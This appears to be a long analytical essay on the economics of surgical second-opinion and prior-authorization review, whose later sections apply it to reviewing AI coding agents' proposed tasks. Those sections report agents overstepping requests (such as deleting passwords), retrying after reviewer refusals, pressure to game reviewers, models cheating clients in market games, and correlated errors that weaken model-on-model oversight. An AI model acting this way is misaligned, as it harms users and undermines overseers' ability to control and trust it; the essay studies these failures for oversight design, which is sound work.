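Suppose an operation costs $5,000 more than the alternative, and the review costs $200 including everyone's time. If review lowers the chance of the operation by 7 percentage points, it saves an average of $350 on treatment, for a net gain of $150. If it lowers the chance by only 3 points, it saves $150 on treatment and loses $50 overall. Review breaks even at 4 points, so a small error in estimating the reduction can make a losing program look profitable.

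The nonconfirmation rate is a poor guide to d, because patients do not always follow the second opinion and some would have declined surgery anyway.

Operations that doctors decide not to propose need a separate term, because nobody pays to review them. If there are r of these for each case doctors submit, the payer saves another r(S − A) per reviewed case. In the example that loses $50 per case, two such operations for every 100 reviewed cases would save another $100 per case, turning the loss into a $50 gain.

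Payers have little reason to count e, because other people bear it. The Institute of Medicine reported that the Mayo Clinic dealt with hundreds of review programs and expected to spend at least $500,000 in 1988 to meet their requirements. A fifth of the doctors who replied to an American Medical Association survey said their offices spent more than six hours a day on complex insurance paperwork. Only 30 percent replied, and doctors who resented review had the most reason to reply. The paperwork for restricted drugs cost far less than the restrictions saved, but a second opinion also requires a patient to travel to another doctor.

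### What the early programs claimed

Most of the reported returns in the table come from the record of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, and the last comes from the study by Worner and colleagues.

| Program | Reported saving per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Cornell's mandatory plan, study published in 1981 | $2.63 |
| Massachusetts Medicaid, study published in 1982 | $3 to $4 |
| Wisconsin Medicaid, 1981 | Almost $22 |
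| Owens-Illinois, a manufacturer, 1983 | More than $4 |
| Cornell's mandatory plan, 11 operations, study published in 1984 | $5.63 |
| Local 32B-J, 1993–94 | $1.34 |

Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) concluded that the value of second-opinion programs "remains an open question". They wrote their review as background for a report to Congress, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a version in 1989. They criticized the studies' control groups, measures and duration, and these criticisms apply to the early claims in the table.

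Without a control group, a program's count of avoided surgeries can include patients who would not have had surgery anyway. Owens-Illinois reported that employees avoided surgery in 97 of 459 cases. In 22 of the 97, the second doctor had agreed that the patient should have the operation. Some of them may have learned about an alternative during the consultation, but others had probably never wanted surgery. One of the two people who reported these results worked for the firm that ran the program.

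The studies also counted different things as costs and savings. Cornell's $2.63 included the value of lost workdays, which matters to patients and employers but does not lower an insurer's bills. Wisconsin's reported net saving of $2.8 million, at almost $22 per dollar, implies that the program cost only about $130,000. In the example with a $5,000 saving per operation and a $200 review, a program would have to prevent 88 operations for every 100 cases reviewed to return $22 per dollar, but Wisconsin estimated that operations fell by a third.

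The price of an avoided operation can overstate the saving, because the hospital still has to pay for its building and most of its staff. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that hospitals may raise their prices to cover these costs, which could shift the expense to other insurers.

The Massachusetts figures depended almost entirely on deterrence. James Scott of HCFA, the agency that ran Medicare, testified that 3 percent of participants gave up surgery after negative opinions and 1.3 percent had surgery they would otherwise have declined, so the net direct effect was 1.7 percent. Comparing confirmed with nonconfirmed patients had suggested 9 percent, partly because that comparison didn't account for patients whom the second opinion persuaded to have surgery. At 1.7 percent, the program in the example would lose $115 per case.

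Scott cited an analysis in which operations under the Massachusetts mandate fell by 23.8 percent, and he attributed all but 1.7 points of that drop to the sentinel effect. The program was an excellent investment if he was right, but it may have lost money if operations were already declining for other reasons.

The same uncertainty applies to patients' health. The research firm Abt Associates found that the Massachusetts program had no appreciable effect on health outcomes, but it studied only patients whose surgeons had recommended an operation. It left out patients whose surgeons had held back from recommending one, who accounted for over nine-tenths of the fall on Scott's figures. All these calculations count it as a saving when a patient goes without a needed operation.

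### The federal mandate that was never adopted

In March 1983 Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, urged HCFA to seek a law requiring second opinions in both Medicare and Medicaid. He estimated that this would save about $157 million a year, $63 million of it in Medicaid and the rest in Medicare. An earlier draft had put the total at $262 million.

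For Medicaid, his staff took the average saving per recipient that Massachusetts, Michigan and Wisconsin had reported, $3.48, and applied it to the whole country. Medicare had never had a mandatory program, so the staff started from its voluntary trials, lowered the nonconfirmation rate, and added a sentinel effect taken from Massachusetts.

HCFA rejected the recommendation. Its officials objected that three northern states might not represent the country, that two of the three had evaluated themselves, and that surgery might have been declining already. They also thought the draft left out the cost of running the program and paying the consultants. They cited Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Greater New York, which found that second opinions for some operations raised its costs. But in May 1983 the agency's own research office called the inspector general's estimates rough and still recommended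 going ahead, with an evaluation after three years.

In March 1985 the Senate committee's staff estimated that Medicare could save much more, between $734 million and $1.18 billion a year on nine operations. They multiplied Medicare's payments for each operation by the share that might be unnecessary, and did not subtract the cost of consultations, administration or other treatment.

Four months later, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress, put the net saving to Medicare at $80 million for ten types of operation. The last column of the table divides the office's figures by about 1.36 million operations, the number implied by its figure of $70 per operation for administrative costs.

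| Budget Office estimate for Medicare, 1986 | Millions of dollars | Per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Saved through fewer operations | 485 | $357 |
| Less savings that existing reviewers would achieve anyway | −185 | −$136 |
| Less alternative treatment | −30 | −$22 |
| Less consultations | −95 | −$70 |
| Less administration | −95 | −$70 |
| Net saving | 80 | $59 |

The Budget Office's estimate is the most careful of the early ones because it includes most of the terms in the net-saving formula. The Office assumed that operations would fall by 7.5 percent, a figure from Abt's study in Massachusetts. It chose that study because the researchers had controlled for other influences on surgery rates, and it excluded tonsillectomies, which had fallen sharply but are rare among elderly people.

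If operations had fallen by 5.3 percent instead of the estimated 7.5, and existing reviewers had achieved the same share of the savings, the program would only have broken even. The Budget Office did not count patients' and doctors' time. If the time and trouble of the extra appointment were worth more than $59 to them, the country as a whole would have gained nothing. The Budget Office called the Medicare savings very uncertain and warned that the costs could exceed them. It estimated another $20 million a year for Medicaid in the states that did not yet have mandates.

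In 1986 HCFA changed course and proposed a mandate for Medicaid alone. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the rule would have made each state require second opinions for at least ten common elective operations, unless the state already had a review program that prevented unnecessary surgery at reasonable cost. That year Congress barred HCFA from issuing the final rule until 180 days after the agency had reported on the subject. HCFA released its report in June 1989 with no recommendations, and in 1990 it tentatively decided to drop the rule.

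Kusserow was still inspector general in 1992, when his office supported withdrawing the mandate he had once wanted. The office maintained that the evidence available in 1986 would have justified the mandate, but found the newer data too few and too inconsistent. It recommended that HCFA decide what data it needed to judge the states' programs. HCFA declined to require any data from the states, at least until it had completed another report to Congress, due in January 1993.

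### What the states found

Only three of the 14 states with mandates in 1990 had evaluated them recently. Michigan ended its program that year, partly because so many patients had surgery despite a negative opinion. The state also reviewed hospital admissions through a separate program, and had found about 3 percent of the operations it checked there to be medically unnecessary. Officials calculated that moving the second-opinion cases into that program would save money and confuse doctors and patients less. They also expected the state to keep up with new treatments better than individual consultants would.

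Michigan therefore judged that one review program was better value than two. The Budget Office had made a similar point about Medicare when it attributed 38 percent of the expected savings to reviewers already at work.

Wisconsin evaluated its program three times. The state's own study in 1981 found a return of almost $22 per dollar. A second evaluation, in 1985, found the program broke even. University researchers then compared the medical costs of patients who had surgery with those of patients who did not, which is close to measuring S − A directly. They had completed this work for two of the ten operations. The program had reduced surgery and Medicaid spending, but it saved more than it cost for only one of the two.

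The organization that evaluated Colorado's program judged it worthwhile because the people it covered had lower surgery rates, but those rates alone do not show that the program saved more than it cost. The organization also reviewed care for Medicare and Medicaid, so it had an interest in finding that review works.

Some evidence supported prior authorization, the main alternative to second opinions. The Institute of Medicine described a study of Medicaid from 1977 to 1984, in which inflation-adjusted spending on hospital care grew by 1.4 percent a year in states with prior authorization and by 6.5 percent in the others. After adjustment for other differences between the states, prior authorization was still associated with a 2.7 percent annual reduction in the number of people who received hospital care. States that adopted it may also have been trying harder to save money in ways the study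 did not measure.

### Why the returns shrank

Cornell's McCarthy was involved in both the oldest and the newest program in the first table. The reported return fell by about half between the two, from $2.63 to $1.34, and so did the consultants' effect on surgery. In the mandatory plan of the 1970s, 11.5 percent of all patients reviewed received a negative opinion and had not had the operation a year later. Among the union members Worner and colleagues studied in the 1990s, the share was 5.4 percent after two years.

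At that level the program could easily have been losing money. Of the 490 patients whose operations the consultants did not confirm, about 304 had no surgery. If 12 percent of the 490 would have gone without surgery anyway, the same share as among Cornell's confirmed patients in the 1970s, the program prevented about 245 operations. If the reported return of $1.34 was based on all 304, the true return was about $1.08, before counting patients' time.

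If consultants confirm nearly every case because surgeons have stopped proposing doubtful operations, d falls but r may stay high. The doubtful operations may return if the payer ends the program. HCFA's officials worried in 1983 that surgeons would instead learn which colleagues could be relied on to agree. In that case both d and r fall, and the savings are lost.

Surgeons can also turn to procedures that nobody reviews. HCFA noted that the states it had examined required second opinions for only one of several methods of prostate surgery, so a fall in that method might hide a rise in the others. Care can also move elsewhere, as it did between hospitals in Philadelphia.

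The Institute of Medicine heard informally that insurers' actuaries had at first expected utilization review to lower an employer's premium by 5 to 10 percent. By 1989 they more often expected 1 to 5 percent for employers that had only recently adopted it. One explanation was that they had underestimated how much outpatient spending and hospital prices would rise, which would mean review never saved as much as people thought. Another was that other payers' review had already changed how doctors practiced, so employers who adopted it late had less left to gain. In that case, review had saved money for payers who had not paid for it.

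The sham-review trial in New York fits either explanation, since the insurer's payments were no lower when reviewers made real decisions.

### Reviewing fewer cases

A payer can increase its net savings by reviewing only the cases where review is likely to change something. Suppose 1,000 operations are proposed, each costing $5,000 more than the alternative, and each review costs $200. Review would prevent 15 percent of the 200 doubtful operations and 1 percent of the other 800. Reviewing all 1,000 would prevent 38 operations and save $190,000, but cost $200,000. Reviewing only the doubtful ones would prevent 30 operations and save $150,000, at a cost of $40,000. The payer would prevent eight fewer operations but gain $110,000 instead of losing $10,000.

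By 1989, companies that bought review services increasingly considered it wasteful to send every patient to a second surgeon without screening first. Guidelines agreed on by the American Medical Association and the two main insurers' associations also allowed payers to review selected services instead of all services.

Spine surgery looks like a good target for second-opinion programs, because the operations are expensive and second doctors often disagree with the recommendation to operate. Antonioli and colleagues found that the program in São Paulo cost less than following the first surgeons' advice would have. They counted only costs to the hospital, not the time patients spent on the extra examinations.

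Insurers' results elsewhere have been inconsistent. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes two programs that insurers started. In one, spine operations fell by 29 percent, from 2.7 per 1,000 members in the two years before the program to 1.9 in the two years after it began. In the other, they rose by 9 percent between 2008 and 2013. Neither change shows the program's effect, because there was no comparison group. Operations might have risen faster without the second program.

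Payers can also decide which requests to review based on the doctor, as gold-card programs do by exempting doctors with high approval rates. These exemptions save both sides the cost of reviews that would change little, but a doctor with a short record can qualify by luck. Suppose an insurer exempts doctors with an approval rate of at least 90 percent, and 80 percent of one doctor's requests deserve approval. If reviewers make no mistakes, this doctor has a 38 percent chance of qualifying based on ten requests and a 5 percent chance based on 50.

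An exempt doctor also has less reason to hold back doubtful proposals. The insurer could keep checking a random tenth of the exempt doctors' cases, but it would need a heavy penalty to deter them. If reviewers detect 70 percent of the unneeded procedures they check, and check one case in ten, they stop only 7 percent of all unneeded procedures. By the deterrence condition, a doctor who cares only about income and gains $1,000 from each procedure would have to lose about $13,300 each time the reviewers caught one. Losing the exemption would cost much less. A doctor who submits 200 requests a year and spends $20 worth of time on each would take more than three years to lose that much to renewed paperwork.

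Exemptions carry less of this risk for prescription drugs, which normally earn the doctor nothing.

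## What independent review of an AI's proposed tasks would involve

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. While working on one task, an agent may propose another, such as rewriting some code, doing more research, or getting access to more of a company's systems. The agent is then the proposer and the user is the principal. Experience with independent review in medicine suggests how a reviewer might help, but any conclusion about AI drawn from surgeons and insurers is an inference. Parts of the comparison fail because an agent earns no fee and loses no time to paperwork.

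### A refactor after a small fix

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that miscalculates the tax on some orders. The agent corrects two lines. It then proposes a refactor of 40 files, which would reorganize the code without changing what it does. The agent explains that the tax rules appear in several places, so the bug could return. The owner can't read the code well enough to judge whether the refactor is needed. If the owner agrees and the bug never returns, that might have happened without the refactor, just as a child's sore throats might have stopped without a tonsillectomy.

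A reviewer would need to see the owner's request, the fix, the existing code and the proposed changes. The project's history would show how often anyone edits the tax-related code. If nobody has touched it for three years, a tidier version will save little work. The reviewer should also look for a smaller alternative, perhaps moving only the tax rules into one file. The computing may cost only a few dollars, but somebody has to check 40 files and repair whatever breaks.

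The reviewer can let the agent refactor a copy of the project, try the same ten future changes on both versions, and compare the time taken and the errors. The trial would miss benefits that take years to appear, and its result would depend on the ten changes chosen, but it would give the owner a direct comparison that a surgical patient can't get, because the same patient can't be both operated on and left alone.

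### Work that nobody requested

Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether the agent did anything beyond the request, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords. They ran paired scenarios with and without a statement of what the agent could touch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 17.1 percent of these scenarios without the statement and in none with it. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for the other three products.

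Other tests give higher and lower figures. *SNARE* (2026), which builds scenarios to provoke this behavior, found it in 19.51 percent of tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports unintended code changes in up to 59.33 percent of cases. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had three recent models continue 100 real coding sessions, and counted refactoring beyond a requested fix as overreach. The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is the least concerning. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model.

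These studies measure what agents do without permission. An agent that always asked first would do well on them even if most of its proposals were pointless, because the user would have to recognize the pointless ones. The studies show that agents can misjudge how much work a user wants, but they don't measure how many of the tasks agents propose are unnecessary.

### Safety, permission and need

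The shop's refactor could pass every test and delete nothing important but still waste the owner's money, just as a safe operation can fail to help the patient.

If the owner agrees to the refactor only because the agent recommended it, the agent has permission, but the work may still be unnecessary. Supplier-induced demand in medicine arises the same way.

Current products mainly check safety and permission. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than 20 default rules for blocking actions. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work, but none of them tests whether a task is worth doing. The reviewer also checks whether the user authorized the action. For example, a request to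 clean up some branches (separate lines of work on the code) does not authorize the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When Codex asks to go outside the sandbox, a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and received no review. The second agent approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven.

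The shop's refactor would normally reach neither reviewer. Auto mode skips edits inside the project folder, which Anthropic says users can check through version control, a record of every change to the code. Codex's reviewer also skips edits in folders that the agent is already allowed to change. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks that deliberately left the user's permission unclear. They found that 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something were file edits that the reviewer did not check. Overall, auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped, though ordinary requests are usually clearer than these.

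| Proposed task | What automated reviewers check now | What a review of need would add |
|---|---|---|
| Refactor within the project | Usually nothing | Whether the rewrite will save more work than it causes |
| More research | Nothing when the agent reads project files; safety and permission for some web requests | Whether the findings could change the user's decision |
| Wider access | Whether the access is dangerous or exceeds what the user authorized | Whether narrower access would be enough |

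Safety and need overlap when an agent requests access, because permissions it does not need are a risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer noticed the mismatch.

Language models may also be better at guarding against danger than against waste. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed models acting as emergency doctors for unnecessary care. The models gave in to 44.0 percent of requests for CT scans and 27.2 percent of requests for opioids. The researchers suggest that models give more weight to immediate harms than to delayed ones. If so, a reviewing model that catches dangerous commands could still approve many pointless refactors.

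Claude Code's plan mode is the closest thing to a review of need in these products. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the agent can study the code but can't edit it until the user approves a plan. The shop's owner would see the 40-file proposal before the work began, but would still have to judge it without independent advice.

### Approval rates and the reviewer's errors

Users approve nearly everything an agent asks to do. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent in its first account of auto mode and 97 percent in August 2026. The automated reviewers also refuse very little, and both companies have estimated how often the reviewers are wrong.

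| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The Codex figure for blocked actions counts only requests to leave the sandbox, and users may have approved some of those requests carelessly. Auto mode's miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

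Even with so few false alarms, most refusals may be mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would then stop about eight of the ten overeager ones and about 40 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in six would be right. The second surgeon in the earlier example faced the same problem, but a wrong refusal there could leave a patient without a necessary operation, whereas a coding agent usually just has to make one more attempt.

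A 97 percent approval rate could mean that agents make good requests or that users don't read them. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

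The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The method is still valuable because it tests whether reviewers are attentive, which health insurers' approval rates cannot show. Researchers could use a similar test to measure how well reviewers judge whether a task is needed, by mixing in refactors that experienced engineers had agreed were pointless and counting how many the reviewer rejected.

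### Language models as sellers of credence goods

Experiments with simulated markets give more direct evidence on how models treat clients who can't judge what they need. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four clients. Each client had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the sellers knew which. The expensive treatment cost the seller 6 units and solved both kinds of problem, while the cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems.

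If no rule prevents it, a seller in this game earns most by providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. GPT-5.1 always planned to do this when clients and sellers met only once, whether it had no stated objective or was told to maximize its own payoff. In the 16-round version, when clients could not recognize sellers from earlier rounds, GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective undertreated 99.8 percent of the clients with big problems. Human sellers in an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules did so 73 percent of the time.

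Overtreatment appeared mainly when the researchers told the model to consider only fairness between seller and client. With that instruction, model sellers undertreated fewer than 2 percent of clients with big problems but sold more expensive treatments to clients with small ones. They overtreated more when clients could recognize them from earlier rounds, so making a seller identifiable does not reliably prevent unnecessary work, at least when the seller is a model.

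*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found similar behavior in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By default, the model often cheated clients, but in an unregulated market it became mostly honest when told to care about fairness or about both sides' total payoff. Only 15 to 20 percent of human experts chose to overcharge. In another version, human experts could delegate their decisions to the model and choose its objective. When clients could see that objective, experts who had chosen one that benefited both sides won business from those who had chosen a selfish one. This suggests that disclosing the objective an operator has set for an AI agent could help users even before anyone reviews the agent's proposals.

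We can infer little from these results about how often a coding agent recommends unnecessary work. The models were prompted to act as participants in a game and find a strategy, which may have encouraged selfish play. They also undertreated clients in some cases when both treatments were equally profitable, so profit does not fully explain their choices. Unlike Mimra and colleagues' experiment with human experts, neither experiment fixed profits so that the bigger treatment paid more.

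*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested something closer to a surgeon's conflict of interest, using instructions that nudged models toward a sponsor's products. GPT-4o, an older model, brought up the sponsored flight in 79 of 100 trials even though the user had asked to book with another airline. An operator who profits from extra work could presumably steer an agent the same way. A company that charges by usage earns more from a 40-file refactor than from a two-line fix, while one that charges a flat subscription may lose money on the refactor.

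### Whether users read the review

An AI reviewer that advises but leaves the decision to the user can help only if the user reads the advice. If its report arrives as another prompt among dozens, users will probably treat it like the other 97 percent.

Users pay more attention to plans. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often, and they describe the whole job before it starts. But a user may reject a plan because Claude misunderstood the request or left something out, so the 39 percent, like a nonconfirmation rate, doesn't measure how much of the proposed work was unnecessary.

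Experienced users also check an agent's work differently from new users. jc-aiwiki, an online notebook, summarizes an Anthropic study of Claude Code from February 2026, before auto mode became the default. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40 percent. The rate of interrupting the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, notes that some users may simply have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. A review of need would fit this habit best if it flagged only a few proposals, each large enough to be worth an interruption.

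Checking the reviewer's advice can take a long time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews code at OpenAI. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5-Codex* (2025) reports that programmers there changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher recalled spending an hour on one comment before realizing it was right. The owner of the shop could not check a comment that way and would have to trust either the agent or the reviewer.

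### A reviewer the agent cannot overrule

A reviewer's refusal is effective only if the agent cannot approve the task itself. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, and asking Claude in the chat to change the mode has no effect. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that an employer's review policy takes precedence over a user's own. A Codex user can approve one retry of an action that the reviewer refused, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse again.

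The agent should not be able to persuade the reviewer to approve a task. Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the results of its actions, it did worse at catching overeager actions. The São Paulo program similarly withheld the first surgeon's diagnosis from its examining doctors.

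A reviewer deciding whether a task is needed can't ignore the agent's reasons altogether, because the case for a refactor may depend on something the agent found in the code. The reviewer could first judge the proposal from the request and the code alone, and then read the agent's explanation. If the verdict changed, the reviewer would have to name the evidence in the code that changed it.

It is less clear who should have the power to refuse an unnecessary task. Pauly argued for refusals because insured patients accept operations whose cost falls mostly on others. A shop owner who pays the whole bill for an agent's work doesn't have this problem and may want only advice. An employee whose company pays for the agent, and whose colleagues must maintain the new code, is more like an insured patient. By analogy, the company has a better case than the agent's supplier for refusing that employee's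 refactor.

### Training in place of lost income

Doctors proposed less when they expected review, apparently in part because they cared about their fees or what their colleagues thought of them. An AI agent has no income to lose, and threats to its position may not affect it the way they would affect a person. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models carried out audits while an audit partner or a company's finance chief pressed them to change their judgment. Adding an inducement, such as a hint about future employment, never made them give in more. The closed models described the finance chief's hint as a threat in almost every explanation and reported it in most trials. The experiment tested resistance to improper pressure, so it does not show how a model would respond to a reviewer looking for weak proposals.

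A refusal can change what an agent does next in the same session. In more than half of cases at OpenAI, Codex continued after a refusal and found an acceptable alternative. Developers would probably have to use the reviewer's verdicts in training to produce a lasting effect like the one on doctors.

Suppose training gives a model 1 point for each approved proposal, takes away L points for each rejected one, and gives nothing when the model makes no proposal. If a is the chance of approval, training favors making the proposal when

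a > L / (1 + L).

If rejected proposals carry no penalty, an AI rewarded for approvals benefits from proposing any task that has some chance of approval. If an approval earns 1 point and a rejection loses 4, proposing a task is worthwhile only when its chance of approval exceeds 80 percent. A reviewer who approves only 30 percent of unnecessary refactors should therefore discourage the AI from proposing them.

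However, the formula rewards approval, whether or not the user needs the work. If the model learned to describe unnecessary refactors persuasively enough to raise their approval rate to 85 percent, the same penalty would no longer discourage them. A heavy penalty also discourages useful but unusual proposals that the reviewer approves only 75 percent of the time. Developers could reduce both problems by also rewarding the model for later results, such as fewer bugs, though those results would take longer to collect.

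Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI already watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, because training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. Lim and Neo note that capable models increasingly recognize artificial tests and adjust their behavior, so any effect of telling a model about review will also be hard to measure.

### Paperwork costs an agent almost nothing

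Unlike a doctor filling in a prior authorization form, an agent can write a detailed justification for a few cents, whether or not the refactor is useful. This makes h close to zero in the condition for when a doctor applies, so the form no longer filters out proposals of little value. A long justification may instead discourage the user from reading it.

Agents can also try again easily, whereas each resubmission under the WISeR pilot takes a doctor's time. If an overeager action had an independent 17 percent chance of passing review at each attempt, it would pass within three attempts 43 percent of the time, though repeated attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. Both companies limit repeated attempts. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex stops after three in a row or ten in its last 50 reviews. According to *Claude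 Code Auto Mode*, auto mode stopped retrying actions its reviewer declined in September 2026.

A limit on proposals could restore some of the tradeoff in choosing what to propose. If the shop's agent could propose only one large task a month, proposing a pointless refactor would keep it from proposing something better that month. This would improve the proposals only if the agent could rank them by their value to the owner.

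Prior authorization forms also gave insurers information, which is useful however long the forms take to fill in. A reviewer could require the agent to try the refactor on a copy of the shop's code and report how much time it saved on ten typical changes. The extra work would hardly burden the agent, but the reviewer could rerun the trial to check the result.

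## Whether an AI reviewer's judgment is independent of the proposer's

A reviewer can check an agent's evidence carefully and still approve a pointless task if both have the same mistaken idea of what is worth doing. The shop's agent may have learned in training that duplicated code always deserves a rewrite. A reviewer that learned the same rule will approve the 40-file refactor for the same reason the agent proposed it. Surgeons can also share a mistaken rule, but an AI reviewer may be a copy of the model that made the proposal.

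### The chance that both miss an unneeded task

Suppose the proposer and the reviewer each fail to recognize a share m of unneeded tasks, and let r be the correlation between their errors. At r = 0, knowing that one of them erred says nothing about the other, and at r = 1 they always err together. The chance that both miss a given unneeded task is

m² + r·m(1 − m).

The first term is the chance if the two parties' errors are independent. The second adds the misses caused by shared errors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 unneeded tasks if m is 20 percent, meaning the proposer fails to recognize 200 of them as unneeded.

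| Correlation r | Tasks that both miss | Share of the proposer's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (4%) | 80% |
| 0.3 | 88 (8.8%) | 56% |
| 0.6 | 136 (13.6%) | 32% |
| 1 | 200 (20%) | None |

The reviewer misses 20 percent of unneeded tasks in every row. A test of the reviewer alone would therefore give the same result each time, even though its value as a second opinion ranges from large to zero.

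The formula describes honest mistakes. If an operator has instructed an agent to sell extra work, a copy of the same model without that instruction may reject the proposal easily. Using the same model as reviewer therefore protects better against a conflict of interest than against shared ignorance.

### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

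Even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice suggests, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, accounted for this and for the difficulty of each question, and still found shared errors among 18 models from six families. A model acting as a judge tended to endorse another model's wrong answers more readily when their failures overlapped more.

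These studies used several kinds of measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the correlation used in the joint-miss formula. The researchers had models pick the better of two responses and compared each choice with a reference answer. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to their results for 400 pairs of responses.

| Models | Average error rate | Correlation r | Both wrong, per 1,000 choices | Share of one model's errors that another catches |
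|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download | 34% | 0.20 | 160 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 8% | 0.56 | 48 | 40% |

The stronger models left fewer errors in total, but each caught a smaller share of the others' errors. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the three strong models were right only 71 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. At those values, a second model would catch about 28 percent of the first one's errors. Some of these shared errors may be cases where the models' answer was defensible and the reference answer was debatable.

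Newer models' errors seem to overlap more, to the extent that the models are more capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The models' mistakes overlapped more in the higher bands, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical study of markets for expert services, draws on such findings to assume that progress removes errors unique to one model faster than errors that models share.

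The correlation also depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters had typically found 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks. A group of weaker models in the same study had an average correlation of 0.90. None of these experiments tested judgments of whether a task was worth doing, so the correlation for those could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

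Adding reviewers helps little when they share errors. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r, a panel of n judges is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The figure for human annotators was 5.8.

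All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. Kohli estimated that a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time, and that the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the gap. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the majority of five consultants did very well only because their mistakes were independent.

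### Models that judge their own work

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests and compared their verdicts with the actual results. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as it passed failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was much lower for other judges, at 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several more. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge overall, with 97 percent of its verdicts right.

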